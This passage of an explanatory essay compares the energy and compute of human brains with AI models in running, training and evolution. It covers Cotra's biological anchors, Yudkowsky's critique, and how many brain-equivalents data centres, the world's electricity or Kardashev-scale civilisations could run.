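Bahi's figures for commercial systems suggest that the model and the brain are closer to equal in energy efficiency. A short chat answer of 250 to 500 tokens, or about 125 to 250 words, takes about 1,200 joules. A person would need 38 to 75 seconds to say that much, and the brain would use 750 to 1,500 joules in that time. If the person first had to spend ten minutes looking up the answer, the brain would use another 12,000 joules, and the model would be far more efficient.

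This comparison may soon be out of date. Google says the energy used by its median text prompt fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025. In May 2024, one prompt would have used as much energy as a brain uses in about 24 minutes.

Programming is harder to compare because agents often fail. *AgentStop* (2026) reports tests of a small coding model on a consumer device, using a set of real software bugs called SWE-bench. A failed attempt used about 3 watt-hours, as much as a brain uses in nine minutes. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) describes a measure that accounts for failures, Panigrahy and Tyagi's energy per successful goal, which divides the energy of all attempts by the number of goals achieved. If an agent fixed half the bugs it tried, at 3 watt-hours an attempt, each success would take 6 watt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 18 minutes. A programmer who fixed the same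 bug faster than that would use less brain energy than the agent uses.

One of Hausfather's prompts has to save him seven and a half hours to break even. Some may well have saved him that much, such as those that set several agents to work on a large geospatial analysis, but the logs don't record how long he would have taken by himself.

### Where to draw the boundary

These comparisons count the energy used by the AI system's servers and cooling, but count only the brain's energy for the person. The programmer's whole body uses about 100 watts, and Hausfather estimates that his laptop uses about 50. Together they use about 150 watts, so 150 watt-hours covers one hour of a programmer's work rather than the seven and a half hours calculated from the brain alone. The agent's total also omits the energy used by the person who has to write the prompt and check the result.

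The AI figures depend just as much on the choice of boundary. Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours falls to 0.10 if Google counts only active processors in some of its most efficient data centres. Hardly any of the estimates in Bahi's database fully include the energy used by servers kept idle in case demand rises, and none of the single-task estimates includes the energy used to make the hardware.

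*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* uses a simple example to explain why an efficiency figure means little without a stated boundary. Suppose a memory starts out with every bit set to 0:

1. A reversible operation copies information about the world into the memory. In principle it can do this while releasing almost no heat.
2. The memory now holds many new bits, so the number of bits learned per joule looks almost unlimited.
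3. To learn something else, the system needs another blank memory. Somebody has to erase the old one, which releases at least the Landauer minimum for each bit, or supply a new one.

The efficiency in step 2 is unlimited because the calculation leaves out the preparation of the blank memory. In the same way, comparing only the running energy of a trained model and an educated adult leaves out the large amount of energy it took to prepare them.

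### A lifetime of learning

A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform about 10^24 FLOP in 30 years. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 500 times the brain's total.

The difference in energy is larger. A 20-watt brain uses 3.5 megawatt-hours over its first 20 years. At Sharma's 10^12 operations per joule, a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 140,000 megawatt-hours, or 40,000 times as much as the brain. That estimate is probably low for Grok 4 because Sharma's figure is for 2026 hardware.

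Smaller training runs also use far more energy than a brain does. Gerke reports that Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell GPUs. At 1,200 watts each, the GPUs would together use 3.5 megawatt-hours in about 46 minutes. At a third of their peak 8-bit speed, they would perform a human lifetime's 10^24 FLOP in less than two days.

Olin-Ammentorp's comparison is more favorable to machines. He counts the energy used by the human learner's whole body, because all of it may help to gather information. Twenty-five years at 100 watts is 22 megawatt-hours, which he finds is about what it takes to train a language model with 10 billion parameters. Mistral Large 4 has a hundred times as many parameters.

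Altman's remark that humans also take energy to train, quoted by Afifi-Sabet, is wrong for any leading model if he meant that a person and a model take similar amounts. His point is much stronger when the training energy is divided by the work that follows, because a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes, while a person's training benefits only one brain.

Suppose a model took 140,000 megawatt-hours to train and then answered a billion messages a day for a year. (OpenAI reported that volume for ChatGPT in December 2024.) Training would add about 0.38 watt-hours to each answer, roughly doubling its energy. Now suppose a person works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years. The 3.5 megawatt-hours of the first 20 years add 44 watt-hours to each hour of work, more than twice what the brain uses during that hour. If the person answers one message a minute, the totals are:

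| | Training per answer | Running per answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, brain only | 0.73 watt-hours | 0.33 watt-hours | 1.06 watt-hours |
| Model | 0.38 watt-hours | 0.34 watt-hours | 0.72 watt-hours |

The inputs are so rough that the two totals are best treated as about equal. The model's total would be higher if its developer replaced it after a few months, or if the total also counted experiments and failed training runs. A model with few users would be much less efficient.

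### Whether to count evolution

These totals leave out the evolution that shaped a newborn's brain, while an AI model usually starts its training with random weights. It therefore seems unfair to count all of the model's training but only 20 or 30 years of the brain's.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation evolution had used. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains, she multiplied the time for which animals with neurons have existed by the number alive at any moment and the average computation in each one:

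10^16 seconds × 10^20 animals × 10^5 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

The average is so low because nearly all of these animals are tiny worms. On this estimate, evolution used 10^17 times as much computation as one human lifetime.

It would be a mistake to count all of evolution's 10^41 FLOP toward the brain, because evolution was also producing digestion, immune systems and millions of other species. Language models benefit from evolution too, because they learn from text that evolved brains wrote, so a full account would have to count the same 10^41 FLOP toward both.

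The size of the genome also limits how much evolution can pass on. Cotra counts about 7.5 × 10^8 parameters in the human genome, about a millionth of the number of synapses in the brain. The genome can't specify each connection separately, so most of the detail has to come from growth and learning. But a short set of instructions can be very hard to find.

Evolution is irrelevant to how much energy one more educated person or one more copy of a model takes, because it has already happened. It matters more to how hard it is to discover a design for general intelligence.

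### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's estimate for evolution was part of a forecast of when AI would transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She started from Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s and multiplied it by ten, on the assumption that engineers' designs would be somewhat less efficient than evolution's. A human-level system would then need 10^16 FLOP/s to run. To estimate the compute needed to train one, she used six comparisons, or "anchors":

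| Anchor | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^24 | 5% |
| Neural network, feedback within minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| Neural network, feedback within hours | 10^33 | 30% |
| Neural network, feedback after years | 10^36 | 15% |
| The genome's parameter count | 10^33 | 10% |
| All of evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The three neural-network anchors extrapolate from past AI systems to one with 10^15 parameters. They differ in how long it takes for the system to get feedback on how well it did. A system learning to write good sentences gets feedback quickly, but one learning to run a company might not get it for years.

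Cotra then projected how fast algorithms would improve, how fast computing would become cheaper and how much developers would be willing to spend. In 2020, 10^33 FLOP would have cost about ten quadrillion dollars, more money than exists. She projected that this would become affordable over the following decades, and estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

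The lifetime anchor got little weight because its estimate seemed too low, at only slightly more compute than OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, a much weaker model from 2020. Later results have supported that judgement, since developers have trained models with far more than 10^24 FLOP and those models still fail at things that people do reliably. A lifetime of computation may be enough for a learner that starts with a human infant's brain, but it wasn't enough for the methods that AI developers had.

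### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky replied in an essay that this approach doesn't work. He argued that a brain and an AI system use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. He also thought that a better design could reach general intelligence with much less hardware than the brain seems to have. To illustrate the problem, Astral Codex Ten imagines a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space and predicts that people will do the same once they can build ships as big as the moon.

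The anchors by themselves constrain the compute requirement very little, since the highest is 10^17 times the lowest. Four of the six still gave dates within about twenty years of 2050. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forecast assumed that affordable compute would grow exponentially, so a thousandfold difference in the requirement moved the date by only a few decades. When Astral Codex Ten changed the weights and several other assumptions, the median date moved only from 2052 to about 2065.

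Defenders of the anchors can reply that AI developers borrowed some of their ideas from the brain, so its use of resources is at least somewhat relevant. Cotra's broader assumptions have also proved fairly accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, credits her with seeing that larger training runs would drive progress and with predicting the AI boom. But it says a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and most forecasts now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. By 2022, Cotra had already moved her median to 2040.

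Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than Cotra forecast, but he gave few testable numbers. The clearest was an even bet on 2030 with the economist Bryan Caplan, which he didn't mean entirely seriously.

Current models partly support his main argument. Mistral Large 4 has about a thousandth of the parameters that Cotra expected a human-level system to need, and it runs on about 1/2,000 of the compute. Though not human-level, it does far more than one would expect from those ratios. Training Grok 4, however, took 500 times the compute of a human lifetime. An estimate based on the brain would therefore have been too high for running these models and too low for training them.

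## How much human-level cognition a power supply could run

Anyone with a finished human-level system could run as many copies of it as their chips and electricity allow. The estimated number of copies is the power supply multiplied by the chips' operations per joule, divided by the operations per second that one copy needs.

### One data centre and the world's electricity

Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle is the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). In November 2026 it had about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, more than the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego uses on average. Its 1,037 megawatts would be enough for about 52 million human brains at 20 watts each.

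If all its chips were as efficient as an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic, the site would perform:

1.037 × 10^9 joules per second × 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule = about 1.5 × 10^21 operations per second

That is 1.5 million brain-equivalents at 10^15 FLOP/s each. The second-largest site, Colossus 2, has about 946 megawatts, enough to power 47 million brains or run 1.3 million brain-equivalents.

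The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency in *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026). That is an average of 3.3 terawatts, or twenty times what the brains of everyone alive use. (Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026) gives a total from the think tank Ember that is 11% higher.) The table shows how many brain-equivalents each supply could run at H100 efficiency:

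| FLOP/s needed to match one brain | New Carlisle | All the world's electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 150 million | 460 billion |
| 10^15 | 1.5 million | 4.6 billion |
| 10^17 | 15,000 | 46 million |
| 10^21 | 1 or 2 | 4,600 |

The last row uses Tim Dettmers's 2015 estimate of the brain's computing speed. If he is right, the largest AI data centre in the world could barely match one person. The power supply is much less uncertain than the brain's computing speed, since Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

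These totals assume that every chip runs at its peak speed. Leading training runs often reach only about 20% of peak, and finished models often run at less than 10%, according to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), a summary of an essay by the company's Dan Fu. At 20%, New Carlisle's 1.5 million brain-equivalents would fall to about 300,000. Newer Rubin GPUs using 8-bit numbers would raise the peak-speed total to nearly 6 million, even after counting the other equipment in their racks.

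The totals also depend on many copies sharing one set of weights. Cannell estimates that a brain-sized network with its own set of weights needs about 300 kilowatts. At that power, New Carlisle could run only about 3,500 of them.

### From a planet to a galaxy

Sharma applies the same method to whole civilisations. He borrows a scale that the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, which ranks civilisations by the power they command. A Type I civilisation uses as much as its planet receives from its star, Type II uses the star's whole output, and Type III uses a galaxy's. His formula is:

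brain-equivalents = share of power used for computing × total power × operations per joule ÷ operations per second for one brain

He assumes 10^12 operations per joule, a realistic figure for 2026 hardware, and 10^16 FLOP/s for a brain:

| Civilisation | Power (watts) | Brain-equivalents using all the power | Using 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity today | 2 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^7 |
| Type I | 10^16 | 10^12 | 10^10 |
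| Type II | 3.8 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^22 | 3.8 × 10^20 |
| Type III | 4 × 10^37 | 4 × 10^33 | 4 × 10^31 |

The figure for humanity's power use includes all the fuel people burn, so it is about six times the electricity supply. The counts assume 10^16 FLOP/s for a brain, and with 10^15 FLOP/s each would be ten times higher. Sharma puts the combined uncertainty at 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude. He uses the brain only as a unit of measurement and does not claim that 10^16 FLOP/s would reproduce a mind.

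He concludes that physical capacity is not what limits machine cognition today. This is true in the sense that AI uses very little of the world's energy. All data centres together used about 0.24% of it in 2024, and he guesses that AI accounted for 5 to 30% of their computing. On his central figures, that was 180,000 to 1.1 million brain-equivalents. (Elsewhere he says that existing capacity is tens of millions, but that would take about four times the energy that every data centre used.)

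Energy looks much less plentiful when the goal is a brain-equivalent for every person. With 2026 hardware, even all of humanity's energy would run only one for every four people. For a population of 10 billion, Sharma's method gives the share of energy that everyone's brain-equivalent would take in 2035 as:

- half, if chips reach 10^13 operations per joule
- 5%, if they reach 10^14
- 0.5%, if they reach 10^15

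### Forethought's estimate of the limits

Forethought's essay, by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, treats the brain as a level of performance that machines can exceed. It measures progress in effective compute, which counts a tenfold improvement in software as equivalent to ten times as many chips. They estimate the room for better software as follows:

1. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP.
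2. If the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4 continued, training GPT-6 would take about 10^29 FLOP.
3. If each of those operations were as useful as one in the brain, GPT-6 would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person. Software could therefore improve by at least five orders of magnitude.
4. The brain is not the limit either, and Davidson estimates that better data and better algorithms could add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude.
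5. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

Step 3 depends on a guess about a future model. Using Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 instead would cut the five orders of magnitude to fewer than three. The estimate of 4 to 12 in step 4 is mostly judgement, as its wide range suggests, though some good arguments support it. For example, people spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, and they differ greatly in ability, which suggests that the typical brain is not the best possible.

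The essay assumes that an 8-bit operation on a chip erases about ten bits. The Landauer bound then allows 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above the 10^13 that the essay takes as today's level. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity when the essay came out, and it suggests this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could multiply the energy supply by another 3,000, bringing the total increase in energy for AI to about five orders of magnitude. Capturing the Sun's whole output would add nine more.

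Altogether, effective compute could grow by about 24 orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth, or 33 using all of the Sun's energy. These are estimated limits, and Davidson and his co-authors warn that progress could slow long before reaching them.

### What kept the brain small

The human brain is a poor guide to the most cognition a power supply could run, because it evolved under constraints that a data centre doesn't have. The most important is probably food. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers (2025) writes that the number of calories a primate eats predicts its number of neurons with 99% accuracy. Cooking let humans get more energy from their food and support larger brains. But he argues that if human brains were any bigger, a pregnant woman's gut couldn't absorb enough nutrients for both her own brain and her baby's.

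The limit on brain size that Dettmers calls a physical limit on intelligence comes from how much food a primate can digest. It doesn't apply to data centers, and the one in New Carlisle already uses as much power as 52 million brains. The other common explanation for the brain's size, that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, doesn't apply to data centers either.

Cooling seems to be a looser constraint. About 45 litres of blood flow through the brain every hour, and the brain's 20 watts of heat warms that blood by less than half a degree Celsius. A brain that used several times as much power could probably stay cool enough, if the body could supply the energy.

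Neurons are also slow, firing at most about 1,000 times a second, while a chip goes through more than a billion cycles in the same time. A data centre could therefore run fewer minds at a higher speed. In principle, New Carlisle's 1.5 million brain-equivalents could instead run as 1,500 minds thinking 1,000 times as fast as a person, each doing a year's thinking in about nine hours.

Today's GPUs probably couldn't run a brain-sized network that fast. In Cannell's example, the chips read 10^15 bits of weights 100 times a second. A thousandfold speed-up would require reading them 100,000 times a second, which would take about 3.7 million H100s, but New Carlisle has enough power for about 1.5 million. A smaller network could run much faster.

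### Reasons the limits may be closer

A shortage of food also favors brains that use little energy. The brain's size is therefore weak evidence of how large a mind could be, but its efficiency may still be a good guide to how much thinking is possible per joule. A company can get around the limit on size by paying for more power, but that doesn't increase the amount of thinking per joule.

A million copies of one mind could do an enormous amount of routine work, but they would not equal a mind a million times better, because they would all know the same things and might all miss the same flaw in an argument. Copies that learned different specialities would make a stronger team, but New Carlisle could run only thousands of them because their weights would differ.

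Adding computation to a single mind may also bring diminishing returns. Dettmers argues that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources, because new ideas mostly refine old ones and the easiest improvements are made first. He cites particle physics, where experiments costing billions have mainly ruled out theories. If each tenfold increase in computing adds the same amount of ability, a mind using all of New Carlisle would be only about six such increases above a single brain-equivalent, and nobody knows how much ability each would add.

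Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that AI systems that do AI research could overcome diminishing returns. Dettmers expects even a superintelligence to fill in gaps rather than set off runaway progress, because it would still need exponentially more resources. The two sides disagree about whether each improvement adds more research ability than the next one requires.

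He also thinks that GPUs have almost stopped improving. He says their performance for the price peaked around 2018, and later gains came from features that engineers can add only once, such as 8-bit and then 4-bit arithmetic. In December 2025 he predicted that AI scaling would last one or two more years. NVIDIA's own figures imply that Rubin does about twice as many operations per joule as Blackwell, which counts against part of his claim. But Sharma, using higher figures for Blackwell, finds no clear gain per chip and says Rubin's advantage is at the level of whole racks. A chip can also use less energy per operation without offering more performance for the price. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but this may be due as much to spending as to better chips.

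Fu replied to Dettmers that developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. If training runs use 20% of the chips' peak speed, better software could make them up to five times as fast, and models in everyday use could gain more than tenfold. He added that current models were trained on older chips than those companies are now installing. In a joint interview, The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers stressed the overhead of moving data from memory, while Fu stressed unused capacity. Fu makes a good case that AI has not yet reached its limits, but a gain of five or ten times is tiny compared with Forethought's 24 orders of magnitude.

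Some of what physics allows may also be impossible to build. In an earlier forum comment, posted as tim_dettmers, Dettmers argued that silicon could never match the brain's density of computation. He said that such a chip would overheat, and that even with perfect cooling nobody could manufacture it, because stacking a few extra layers of memory already ruined too many chips. A data centre can avoid the heat problem by spreading its chips out, though the longer wires use more energy. His objection matters little for the New Carlisle estimate, which is based on existing chips, but much more for Forethought's 6.5 orders of magnitude, which require devices that nobody knows how to make.

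### From human-level to decisive capability

At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain-equivalent running on an H100 draws 0.7 kilowatts, which costs seven cents an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. Human-level cognition could therefore be very cheap to run. But a capability that lets its owner overpower or outcompete everyone else requires much more than cheap electricity.

Every estimate of how many brain-equivalents a power supply could run assumes that the software exists, but it would first have to be developed and trained. Sharma estimates that a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP uses 83 gigawatt-hours, which the New Carlisle site could supply in a little over three days. If training a human-level system took 10^33 FLOP, as in Cotra's middle estimates, the same site would need about 30,000 years at the same energy per FLOP. The actual requirement may be much lower, but we can't infer it from the energy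 needed to run a system.

A developer also has to run experiments. Experiments on new AI designs use chips that would otherwise run copies of the existing system. Other experiments depend on the physical world, and a mind that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person still has to wait for a factory to be built or a drug trial to finish.

Physical work also requires computing. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* considers the possibility that controlling each robot in real time takes 10,000 high-end GPUs, in which case New Carlisle could operate about 150 robots. If one GPU per robot is enough, as 10^15 FLOP/s roughly implies, it could operate 1.5 million.

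Even a capable AI system can fail to save time. Dettmers spent more than 100 hours building AI agents to handle his email, then timed himself and found he was faster using Gmail alone. He expects the use of AI to depend more on how well people fit it into their work than on how capable it is.

Rivals can buy cheap cognition too. Epoch AI lists five planned sites of more than 1,500 megawatts, all due by 2028, including sites for Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. To gain a decisive advantage, one developer would need much better software than the others, or enough of a head start to use the cheap cognition before they caught up.
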